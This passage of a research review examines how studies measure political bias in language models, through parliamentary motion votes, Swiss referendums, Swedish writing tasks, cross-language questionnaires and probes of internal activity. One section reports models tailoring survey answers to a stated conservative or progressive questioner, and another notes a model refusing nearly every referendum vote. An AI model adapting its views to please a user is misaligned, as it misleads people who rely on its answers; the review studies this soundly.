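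It is also not safe to assume that every right-wing party votes against most motions. According to Dier&Recht's *Dieronvriendelijk stemgedrag tijdens Schoof I* (2025), another campaign group's count, the PVV regularly provided the majority for animal-friendly motions while it was in government. Party behaviour also changes with circumstances. Louwerse and Otjes (2011) found that when the PVV agreed to support a minority government in 2010, it became constructive on the subjects in their agreement and stayed confrontational on the rest.

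The models' agreement with the parties follows a similar order in three parliaments with different governments, which is reasonable evidence that the models lean left. The size of the gaps between parties means little until someone publishes the rates of support or corrects for them.

### Changing the party behind a motion

The team's other experiment avoids much of this problem. It presents each motion again under the name of every party in the parliament, so only the party cue can change the vote. The Entity Bias Index (EBI) measures the change for model *l* and party *x*:

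EBI_l(x) = 100% × (1/n) × Σ [R_l(x, i) − R_l(−, i)]

R_l(x, i) is the model's vote on motion *i* when the prompt names party *x*, and R_l(−, i) is its vote when the prompt names no party. For this index, a vote for the motion counts as 1 and a vote against it counts as 0.

Suppose a model supports six of ten motions when the prompt names no party. When the same motions are attributed to the Enterprise Party, it stops supporting three of the six and supports one that it had opposed. The net change is −3 + 1 = −2, so the EBI is −20 per cent. Four votes changed, but the EBI gives only the net change. The paper's charts show increases and decreases separately, so Águila-7B can have both a positive and a negative bias towards the same Spanish parties.

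Support fell most clearly for right-wing parties:

- In the Netherlands, these were the VVD, SGP, PVV and FvD.
- In Norway, they were the Conservatives and the Progress Party.
- In Spain, they were the PP and VOX.

GPT-4o mini reacted strongly against right-wing parties in all three countries, and GPT-3.5 reacted most strongly against the PVV and VOX. Other reactions had little to do with ideology. Mistral-7B became less supportive of nearly every Norwegian party, and DeepSeek-7B became less supportive of almost every Spanish party. Llama 2 became more supportive of parties in general, including the Dutch farmers' party, BBB. NorskGPT reacted in favour of the Socialist Left but against both the far-left Red party and the Conservatives.

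Chen and colleagues report that the negative effects were stronger and more consistent than the positive ones. This may be partly because a model that already supports 90 per cent of motions can gain at most 10 points when the prompt names a party, but can lose up to 90. That limit is the same for every party, though, so it doesn't explain why support fell more for right-wing parties. If the EBI is −20 for the Enterprise Party and −5 for the Workers' Party, the model's support for identical texts is 15 points lower for the Enterprise Party than for the Workers' Party, however often the model votes "for" in general.

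That makes the EBI the best evidence of unequal treatment in the study. The cause is less certain. A party name can change what a vague sentence seems to mean, as with the Austrian manifesto statements. The model may also have learned that other parties often vote down the PVV's motions. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing vague motions with precise ones, such as a request to raise a named tax by a stated amount. If the gap persisted for the precise motions, a difference in meaning would be an unlikely cause.

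### Rewording the prompt

To see whether the results depended on the wording, the team tried five variations of the prompt on the Dutch and Norwegian motions. One added detail, one reversed the order of the two options, and three replaced "for" and "against" with "agree" and "disagree", "support" and "oppose", or "favourable" and "detrimental". They then counted the motions on which a model changed its vote under any of the variations:

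brittleness = motions on which the vote changed / all motions

Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Llama 2 changed their votes most often, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. The models' positions on the CHES scales, their agreement with the parties and their responses to party names hardly changed. This largely rules out the possibility that the GPT models picked whichever option came first, which is a real risk with political questionnaires.

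But none of the five variations reversed what a motion asked for, so a model that supported every motion would pass all of them by giving the same answer each time. The team similarly noticed that models with a strong tendency towards one answer were less likely to change it when the wording changed.

The measure of certainty has the same limitation. For each vote, the team compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers:

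certainty = larger probability / sum of both probabilities

The certainty score runs from 0.5, when the model is undecided, to 1. The GPT models usually scored close to 1, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of strong and stable ideological commitments. But a model that tended to answer "for" regardless of the motion's content would score just as high.

A better check would put each motion to the model in two versions, such as "keep the maternity ward in Norvik open" and "close the maternity ward in Norvik". A model that answers consistently should support one and oppose the other. One that supports both is agreeing regardless of content, and researchers could leave such motions out or count them separately. Someone would have to check the reversed versions by hand, since the opposite of "investigate whether the ward is safe" isn't obvious.

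### Old models and later tests

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. The open general-purpose ones have seven to nine billion parameters, and the two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, were its cheaper options. None is close to the leading models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

Later studies address related questions but do not repeat the experiment. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), 66 models answered a Swiss political questionnaire and voted on referendum proposals. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares commercial models' reasoning with the explanatory statements that accompany Romanian bills. According to its review of earlier simulations, the results are sensitive to wording, and models default to progressive positions when they are not told whom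 to represent.

Comparing current models' results on the PoliBias test with the original ones will require care. Guessing moves a model towards the position of someone voting at random, and newer models should need to guess less often. They could therefore land further from the centre than GPT-3.5 did just because they understand more of the motions, even if their political lean is no stronger.

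## Whether party-based scores predict what models do on other tasks

Chen and colleagues place models among the parties by how the models vote on motions. People mostly use chatbots for other tasks, such as explaining a proposal or drafting a letter, so a model's position matters mainly if it predicts how the model handles those tasks. Switzerland is a good place to check whether one political test predicts another, because its politicians answer a detailed questionnaire before elections and its parties issue recommendations before every referendum.

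### A questionnaire and 48 referendums

Joel Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* used both. The questionnaire comes from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. Barmettler put 67 of its 75 questions to 66 models, leaving out eight on budgets because they need a different kind of answer, and compared the results with the answers of 184 elected members of the National Council. "Yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0:

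agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − member's answer)² / 100²)

Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, also voted yes or no on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. A ninth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused almost every time. The main version of the test used the short German summary from the official voters' booklet, without the arguments for and against. Agreement with a party was the share of a model's votes that matched the party's recommendation.

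On the questionnaire, the models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. On the referendums, five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, a centre party. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 points lower than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was 6 points lower.

Barmettler summarised each model's pattern with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the parties' order from left to right with their order by agreement:

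ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here, *d* is the difference between a party's two ranks and *n* is the number of parties (six). ρ is −1 if agreement falls with every step to the right. The eight models' average ρ was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums.

The positive figure can come from a peak in the middle rather than a lean to the right. Suppose a model's agreement with the six parties, from left to right, is 45, 50, 60, 75, 70 and 48 per cent. The ranks by agreement are 1, 3, 4, 6, 5 and 2, so Σ d² is 22 and ρ is 0.37. Yet the model agrees with the party furthest to the right about as little as with the one furthest to the left.

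### What eight models can show

All eight models had a higher correlation on the referendums than on the questionnaire. If each correlation had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all eight changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008. Barmettler reports this p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and it is the lowest the test can give with eight models. The result is good evidence that the increase doesn't depend on one or two unusual models. But all eight voted on the same 48 proposals, so an unusual set of proposals could have raised all eight correlations.

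Barmettler also found that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how much more it agreed with the Social Democrats than with the People's Party on the referendums (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55). With only eight models, however, the test could easily miss a moderate link. The 66 models that answered the questionnaire also differed less from one another on its main left–right dimension than the members of most single parties did, which leaves little variation to predict from.

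The questionnaire predicts people's behavior better than models'. Smartvote compared politicians' answers with their votes in parliament from 2019 to 2023 and found that they mostly matched. Party discipline probably helps politicians stay consistent, but the result suggests that the questions aren't too abstract to predict votes.

### From four answers to two

The questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums two. Barmettler argues that this lowers agreement in general but can't change which side of the spectrum a model agrees with more. In principle, it can. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to three questions:

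| | Answers | Agreement with four options | Agreement with two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' Party | Yes, yes, no | 77 | 67 |
| Enterprise Party | Rather no, rather no, rather yes | 83 | 33 |

The model is closer to the Enterprise Party with four answer options and to the Workers' Party with two, because squaring the differences favours parties that give mild answers.

This probably doesn't explain the Swiss result. Barmettler notes that the formula may slightly inflate agreement with centrist parties, but on the questionnaire the models agreed more with the left. Recalculating the questionnaire scores with every answer reduced to yes or no would settle the question.

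### Remembered outcomes

The models may have learned the referendum results from their training text. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler compared referendums held before and after each model's release and found no significant difference in how often the models matched the result. Command A, for example, matched 80 per cent of the earlier results and 75 per cent of the later ones. But only eight referendums came after its release, too few to detect anything but a very large drop.

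Barmettler also argues that remembered results couldn't explain the move to the centre, because a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. But a voter who always sides with the winner agrees with each party exactly as often as that party wins, and so will look like a centrist if centre parties win most often. GPT-5.4 sided with the winner in all but one vote, so its agreement with the parties may reflect little more than how often each of them won.

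Models could also have picked up the general tone of Swiss news without remembering any results. In *Abstimmungsmonitor ZB November 2025*, Udris (2025) reports that Swiss media tend to be negative about popular initiatives, which citizens launch, and positive about proposals from the authorities. DeepSeek's answers matched the government's recommendation on 89 per cent of votes and Die Mitte's on 88 per cent, so they can't show whether it was following the government or the political centre.

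### Voting no in both directions

Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large on 40. Barmettler classified a yes vote as progressive on 23 proposals and conservative on 17. The table compares the two models with imaginary voters who always vote progressive or always vote conservative.

| Voter | "No" when yes was progressive | "No" when yes was conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 94% |
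| Mistral Large | 78% | 88% |
| Always progressive | 0% | 100% |
| Always conservative | 100% | 0% |

The two rates do not differ significantly for either model. A left–right lean would have made one rate much higher than the other, so Barmettler concludes that both models are averse to change.

This aversion still affects the models' agreement with the parties, as any habit of giving the same answer would. According to Barmettler, left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that nearly always votes no will appear right-wing. A researcher who saw only the agreement scores could easily mistake the model's caution for conservative views.

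The format of the question is another possible cause. In one of Braun's German tests, a smaller Mistral model judged 22 per cent of contract clauses void when it could choose between "valid" and "void", but 69 per cent when asked whether the clause was valid, yes or no. The test didn't ask about changing a law, so a bias against change can't explain the difference. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models are strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". A researcher could test Grok and Mistral by asking whether the existing law should stay as it is, since a model biased against change would answer yes.

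### Swedish parties and 148,000 texts

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén et al., 2026) tested what models write when users ask for writing help, before Sweden's September 2026 election. The study combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media posts. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models wrote 148,302 responses in total.

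Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each text from +2, entirely for the proposal, to −2, entirely against it. The planned check of 540 ratings by human coders was still unfinished when the study appeared. A model's position on a proposal is its average rating in the neutral version, leaving out refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts rated +2, one rated +1, 25 rated 0, 17 rated −1 and 20 rated −2:

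position = (11 × 2 + 1 − 17 − 20 × 2) / 74 = −0.46

Grok was the most distinctive model, mainly on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

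The other five models, on average, supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the existing gender law, which suggests that they often argued for whatever the prompt proposed. The neutral prompts may have encouraged this, since one asked for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro. With these prompts, no model wrote mostly negative texts about any of the 107 proposals. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, similarly found that prompts built from templates made models seem to lean further towards the position in the prompt than more natural requests did. The gap between Grok and the others is more reliable, because all six models received the same prompts and Grok was more conservative whichever political side the proposal favoured.

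#### What "the middle" means

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the study found no clear preference for any party. Karlgren's news article about the study, *Forskare* (2026), calls the chatbots "centerpartister", supporters of Sweden's Centre Party. The study doesn't support that headline. The Social Democrats were the closest party for all six models, although Grok was practically as close to the conservative Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

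To compare models with parties, Bruinsma and colleagues used the positions that Swedish voting guides give for 97 of the proposals. The distance from a party is:

distance = average of |model's position − party's position|

Depending on the model, the closest party was 1.45 to 1.52 points away and the furthest was 1.78 to 1.92. No party could be very close to a model that wrote balanced texts, because the guides give parties only the values −2, −1, +1 and +2. If the Workers' Party always answers "completely agree" or "completely disagree" and the Enterprise Party always answers "agree" or "disagree", a model that scores 0 on everything is 2 points from the Workers' Party and 1 point from the Enterprise Party. The model seems to favour the Enterprise Party only because that party gives milder answers.

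Two models with middle positions can also behave very differently on other tasks. GPT and Grok are both closest to the Social Democrats, but GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok did so on only nine and wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of the proposal on 50.

When the user called a proposal a good idea, 83 to 93 per cent of the texts supported it, depending on the model, and 97 to 99 per cent opposed it when the user called it a bad idea. Most texts therefore took the position the user asked for. These figures alone don't show whether the models helped the left and right equally, since each side supports some proposals and opposes others.

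#### Other tests of the same model families

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a Washington Post test that asked models political questions. An analysis quoted by The Living Library looked at how conversations with chatbots shift people's views. Their results fit the Swedish ones only in part:

| Model family | Swedish writing tasks | Washington Post questions | Conversations |
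|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Mostly balanced | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases | Nudges users towards the centre-left |
| Gemini | Similar to Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral | Both perspectives in 93% of cases | Nudges users towards the centre-left |
| Grok | More conservative than the others on migration, crime and gender | Leans left more often than not | Nudges users towards the centre-right |

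The tests used different questions and, in at least some cases, different versions of the models, so the task may not be the only reason the results disagree. Still, the most balanced chatbot in the Swedish results was one of the least balanced in the Washington Post's test.

### Changing who asks

A model's answers can also change when the task and question stay the same. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models for sycophancy, the tendency to adapt answers to what a user seems to want. They asked each model the same American survey questions and varied only a sentence about the person asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

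Each model's answers were compared with the answers Democrats and Republicans gave to the same questions in real surveys. A model's distance from a party's supporters is roughly the average number of steps between its answer and theirs on the list of options. The table covers the 500 questions that divided the parties most.

| Person asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
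|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points for the conservative, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. Measured by distance, the models moved about eight times as far right for the conservative as they moved left for the progressive.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models assume a left-leaning questioner when the prompt doesn't describe one. On 30 of the most divisive questions, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With no description, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75 per cent of the time, not far below the 87 per cent when the prompt described a progressive Democrat. In a separate test, 94 per cent of the models' descriptions of the questioner mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure.

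The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The models rated the undescribed person's politics at 3.9 on average, close to the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Answers also hardly changed when the person was a student, a retiree or "an ordinary American", so researchers aren't the only ones who see the lean to the left. The sentence about the conservative is also ambiguous, because a model could read it as a request to answer *as* a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but not all of it.

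The conservative cue has a large effect whichever explanation is right. The study covers only American politics, but researchers could easily repeat it with parliamentary motions. They would ask a model to vote on the Norvik maternity ward motion twice, once when the user supports the Workers' Party and once when the user supports the Enterprise Party. This would test how the model reacts to its user, while changing the party behind the motion tests how it reacts to the proposal's author.

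### One score or several tendencies

A single score from parliamentary records therefore describes a model's behaviour on one task, with one kind of prompt and one kind of user. If a model votes with left-wing parties on Dutch motions, a researcher can say that it leans left when voting on such motions. The researcher would need similar results from at least one other task, such as writing, and from users with different politics before calling it left-leaning in general. In Barmettler's study, the language of the question also changed some models' votes.

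Scores that disagree can still be valid, because different tasks may reveal different real tendencies. A person can want shorter hospital waiting lists and still vote against Anna Berg's motion because of its cost. Similarly, a model might agree with left-wing principles, reject most specific changes to the law and write balanced essays. Barmettler interprets the Swiss results in much the same way, comparing the models to cautious civil servants. Debevc and colleagues also found no simple link between tasks. When they told models to play political roles, the effects on detecting hate speech and judging sentiment were modest and didn't follow simply from the role's place on the Political Compass.

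But two tests can also disagree because one or both are noisy. Reliability is the correlation between a test's results and those of an equivalent test with new questions, and it limits how well one test can predict another:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.5 and the tendencies they measure have a true correlation of 0.8, the observed correlation will be only about 0.4. With eight models, that would not be statistically significant.

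The defence therefore works only if each tendency is stable within its own task. As a first check, a researcher could divide Barmettler's 48 referendums at random into two sets of 24, calculate each model's agreement with the parties in both, and repeat this many times with new divisions. If the models that sided most with the left in one set usually did so in the other, the referendums would be measuring something stable that the questionnaire misses. If the order changed each time, the votes would be too noisy to show whether the questionnaire predicts them.

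## Whether scores can be compared across countries and languages

Chen and colleagues place the models somewhat further left in Norway than in the Netherlands. The models may really favour the left more when they vote on Norwegian motions. But the experts who rated the Norwegian parties may also use the left–right scale differently from those who rated the Dutch parties, or the models may answer differently in Norwegian than in Dutch.

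A score has measurement invariance if it means the same thing in different countries, languages or groups. Suppose experts in three countries each rate a party at 6 on economic left–right. Where the party really stands depends on how the experts use the scale:

rating = 5 + shift + stretch × (true position − 5)

| Country | Shift | Stretch | True position of a party rated 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: experts use the scale as intended | 0 | 1 | 6 |
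| B: experts place every party a point too far left | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| C: experts keep their ratings close to the middle | 0 | 0.5 | 7 |

Statisticians distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- **Configural:** the scale covers the same things everywhere. In each country, for example, low taxes and light regulation both count as right-wing.
- **Metric:** a step of one point is also the same size everywhere, so researchers can compare the distances between parties.
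- **Scalar:** the same position also gets the same rating everywhere, so a 6 in one country equals a 6 in another.

Countries A and B reach the metric level, but no two of the three countries reach the scalar level. The parties are in the correct order within each country, because shifting or stretching all their scores together doesn't change the order.

### Checking expert ratings with invented parties

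Each CHES expert rates the parties of one country, so Swedish and British experts don't rate any of the same real parties. To link their ratings, every expert also rates anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented parties. Because the descriptions are identical, a systematic difference between countries' ratings of them must come from how the experts use the scale.

Bakker, Jolly and colleagues (2014), in *The European Common Space*, describe an earlier survey in which Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did. The order reversed after the researchers used vignettes about invented people to correct for differences in the standards the two groups applied.

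In the 2010 wave of CHES, experts rated three invented parties. One wanted steeply progressive taxes and active regulation, one accepted a safety net but preferred spending cuts to new taxes, and one wanted small government. Nearly 89 per cent of the experts put them in the expected order. On average, the Greek experts rated the last two as equal, so the team left Greece out and placed 118 parties from 14 other countries on a common scale.

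In most of these countries, the parties' order on the common scale correlated above 0.90 with their order in the original ratings, and the lowest correlation was 0.81. This is weak evidence that the original ratings are comparable between countries, because the order within Sweden would still be correct if every Swedish expert placed every party a point too far left.

Bakker, Jolly and Polk (2022), in *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions*, ran a better test by comparing original and corrected positions for 249 parties across Europe at once. The two sets of positions had correlations between 0.97 and 0.99 on economic left–right, GAL–TAN and European integration. The correction changed the order of parties least on GAL–TAN, which surprised the researchers because that scale's core issues vary between countries.

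Vignettes can't fully solve that problem. Experts in two countries may place an invented party at the same point on the scale, but a real party in one country may score 8 on GAL–TAN mainly because of its position on abortion, and a party in the other mainly because of its position on immigration. If a language model responds more negatively to restricting abortion than to restricting immigration, it will treat the two parties differently despite their equal scores.

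The differences are larger outside Europe. *A global scale of economic left-right party positions* (De la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2023) analysed ratings of 428 parties in 47 countries, including the United States, Australia, Israel and much of Latin America. American experts placed an invented centrist party considerably further left than other experts did. Correcting for such differences moved American parties to the right and Latin American parties to the left.

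The original and corrected positions had a correlation of 0.98, and the published version (2025), which adds Canada, reports 0.992. But so few of the parties are American that even a large error in their ratings would hardly lower the overall correlation. The published version advises caution when comparing regions. Within Europe, the economic ratings seem comparable enough for most purposes.

### Parties, language and translation

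Even a perfect party scale wouldn't make the models' positions comparable across countries. A model that votes at random lands near the average rating of a country's parties. If that average is 5.5 in one parliament and 4.5 in another, the model appears a full point further left in the second. Parliaments also vote on different motions. If a model supports higher pensions but opposes higher fuel taxes, its position depends on which of them the parliament debated.

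The language of the prompt and errors in translation can add further differences. Suppose a researcher tests a model on motions from Anna Berg's parliament and from a neighbouring one, first in the original languages and then in English:

| Motions from | Position in the original language | Position in English |
|---|---|---|
| Berg's parliament | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Neighbouring parliament | 4.8 | 4.6 |
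| Gap | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Both sets of motions are in English, so prompt language can't explain the gap of 0.4. That gap must come from the parties, the motions or uneven translation. The other 0.6 comes from the original languages or the translations. To separate these two causes, the researcher could repeat the test with a second, independent translation. If the positions hardly changed, translation errors would be an unlikely cause.

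Lerner and Yvon warn that such errors may not affect all parties equally. In *Large Means Left* (2025), which places models along a parliament's seating order, translating the statements led the models to give more definite answers and strengthened their measured lean.

Multilingual countries make it easier to isolate the effect of language, because the parties and issues stay the same. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* used the same Swiss questions in four national languages. Researchers could also keep the language the same and change the parties by comparing Dutch-language motions from Belgium and the Netherlands.

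### One questionnaire in three languages

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri tested how much language matters when the questions stay the same. They gave five models the Political Compass test in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. They submitted each statement separately, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The table shows the economic scores, from −10 (furthest left) to +10 (furthest right).

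| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

All five models stayed on the economic left in every language, but their order changed. Mistral Large was the least left-wing in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Depending on the language and the axis, four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places relative to English. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that some models were nearly tied, but on the economic axis every pair that swapped was at least half a point apart in English.

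The team then tested whether the official translations caused the shifts by having a translation program produce new Spanish and French versions. Of the 13 clearest shifts, 12 remained, so poor official translations can't explain most of the differences. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, which shrank from −1.7 to −1.2 and now depended on which questions the test included.

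The wording of the questionnaire also affects scores. When the team paraphrased it by translating it into German and back, the 2.1-point difference between GPT-3.5's economic scores in English and Spanish disappeared. In English, four models scored 0.9 to 2.5 points further right on the paraphrased version, a change as large as many of those between languages. The team ran the two versions in separate sessions, so wording may not account for all of that change. Results on a different political test also varied by language, but individual models did not shift in the same ways.

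A researcher therefore can't correct for language by subtracting a fixed amount from every French score. The problem may also be smaller with better questions. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite work by Weeber and colleagues, who found negligible overall differences between five Western European languages on 239 statements from voting guides. That result covers only the six of 15 models that were multilingual and passed their robustness checks. Some of the apparent effect of language may be instability that shows up whenever anything about the prompt changes. Parliamentary motions resemble voting-guide statements more than the Political Compass, but nobody has yet run the same check on them.

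### Sixteen languages and open-ended writing

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, published in November, examined what models write instead of which option they choose. They tested 11 models from five countries in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination of model, language and topic, they located a "neutral point":

1. The model writes ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests.
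2. Other programs turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A simple classifier learns to tell the passages for and against apart.
4. The classifier scores the neutral passages from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for), and their average gives the neutral point.

Amayuelas and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from each source. They report each source's share of the systematic variation, which is only 12 per cent of the total variation. The right-hand column shows these as shares of the total.

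| Source | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, including how it interacts with topic | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic | 26% | 3.1% |
| Model | 12% | 1.4% |
| Differences between passages within a combination | not included | 88% |

Language affected scores about five times as much as the choice of model, but differences between passages on the same topic in the same language were far larger than either effect. These differences remained when the team removed the randomness from the models' writing, so they came mostly from the wording of the prompts. Comparing one essay in Thai with one in English therefore shows very little about the effect of language.

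Most of the language effect also depended on the topic. The same language could shift the neutral point in opposite directions on democracy and gender, so no language was generally more conservative. The pattern was similar across models, with a correlation of 0.61 between the average of ten models and the eleventh.

That similarity could come from the models' shared training text or from the translated prompts, which were the same for all 11 models. Amayuelas and colleagues had a separate model check the translated phrases, and it gave 89 per cent of them its top score for equivalence. Words such as "regarding" and "opposing" scored lowest. Swapping one such word for a synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. Translation differences would therefore have to be considerably larger than a synonym swap to explain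 the whole language effect.

The neutral point may also differ between languages, because the model itself writes the two sets of passages that define the ends of each scale. Suppose a model writes equally balanced neutral passages in Thai and English but a much milder case against immigration in Thai. The Thai neutral passages will resemble that milder case more closely, so the neutral point will shift even though the neutral passages are just as balanced. Having bilingual raters place passages from several languages on one scale would avoid this. Three human raters scored passages in four languages, and their average scores for each topic correlated with the classifier's at 0.51 to 0.77, but each rater compared passages only within a language.

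The team also had a model judge 12,318 pairs of passages for even-handedness. It rated 14.5 per cent of them as unequal, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, and it judged the help better on the "for" side 11.5 times as often as on the "against" side. Two other judges agreed on which topics were worst but not on the overall rate, which one of them put at only about 3 per cent. As with expert surveys, the ranking of topics is therefore more reliable than the overall rate.

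### How models represent politicians from Congress and the European Parliament

A model may also have learned more about one parliament's politics than another's. *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) looked for information about ideology in models' internal activity. The researchers prompted three models of about seven billion parameters to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians (the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress). Just before each model began a statement, they recorded the activity of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different words (Llama 2 7B has 1,024).

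For each head, they fitted a linear probe, a formula that multiplies the head's activity values by a set of weights and adds up the results:

predicted ideology = θ · x

Here, *x* is the list of activity values and θ is the list of weights. Kim and colleagues fitted the probes on half the politicians to predict each one's position on a scale built from roll-call votes, then tested them on the other half. The best heads reached rank correlations of about 0.85. The probes also worked on news outlets. Changing the activity of those heads made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative.

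Much of this correlation could come from distinguishing Democrats from Republicans, as with O'Hagan and Schein's scores for senators. With two equally large parties that don't overlap, a program that gave every Democrat one score and every Republican another would reach a correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87.

In a Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) repeated the experiment with 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The table shows the rank correlation for the best head in each model.

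| Politicians and task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress 2019–2021, write a statement | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| US Congress 1999–2005, write a statement | 0.83–0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80–0.81 |
| European Parliament 1999–2004, write a statement | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| US Congress 2019–2021, reverse the letters of the name | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The probes worked almost as well on Congress in the same years, so the age of the European data isn't the main problem. Nourji suggests that English-language training text mentions European members less often, that much of the text about them is in other languages, and that the European left–right scale may not match the American one.

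The last row supports the first of these explanations. Even on a task unrelated to politics, an American politician's name alone produced a correlation of at least 0.68. Nourji didn't run this test with European names. Doing so would have shown how much of the gap comes from the models having little information about the politicians.

The heads that worked best for Congress also tended to work best for the European Parliament, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92 between the two rankings. This suggests that the models use some of the same components for both. But Nourji fitted new weights for the European Parliament, so we can't tell from this result whether the same activity means the same position in both places. Applying the American weights directly to European politicians would test that.

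### What doesn't carry over to other parliaments

A left–right scale does not capture some political conflicts. Suppose a Norvik League wants independence for its region and attracts both socialists and business owners. If parties on the left and right divide equally over a motion on regional self-government, the motion gets no weight on the scale, so a model could oppose every such motion without its position changing. The same problem arises wherever the main conflict concerns language, ethnicity or religion. Researchers then need either a separate scale for that conflict or a measure of the model's agreement with each party, corrected for chance.

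Party discipline affects how well a single party position represents members' votes. Chen and colleagues reduced the votes of Spanish members to one position per party, so a party that split 51 to 49 would have counted the same as a united one. This loses little information where members nearly always vote together. Where discipline is looser, it would discard much of the disagreement within parties, and researchers should compare models with individual members instead.

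Voting records are a poor basis for comparison where a government restricts the opposition. If only approved parties can win seats and most motions pass unanimously, any model that usually votes "for" will usually agree with every party. A model that supports the government on every disputed question could also look centrist, because the parties it would disagree with most have no votes in the record.

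Studies built on parliamentary records come mostly from Europe and the United States, with a little from Canada and Japan. The Japanese work, by Kato and colleagues, used models to place politicians and didn't test the models for bias. Studies with wider coverage generally use other material. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) covers more than 50 countries and over 30 languages, including Amharic, Pashto and Zulu, but doesn't use parliamentary records. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) uses the Political Compass. These studies can show that a model's answers change with the language, but not whether it treats the parties in Pakistan's parliament equally.

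Results from less familiar countries may also reflect a model's lack of knowledge more than its political lean. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, six models tried to reconstruct the official reasons for 15 Romanian law proposals. They did well on routine proposals, such as those that put EU directives into national law, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual ones. A model that misunderstands a motion will still vote on it, and that vote will count towards its position. CHES now has ratings for Latin American parties, so researchers could extend the voting tests to Latin America, but they would first need to check that the models understand the motions.

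### Comparisons that hold up

Comparisons between models are safest when every model votes on the same motions, in the same language and with the same prompt. If experts place all of a country's parties a point too far left, every model's score shifts left too, and the order of the models stays the same. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compared 42 models this way on 1,221 votes in the US Congress. The models covered nearly the whole range between the two parties, with GPT 5.4 among the most conservative and Llama 3.2 1B among the most liberal. That order applies to American bills in English and could change in Spanish, as Mistral Large's scores show.

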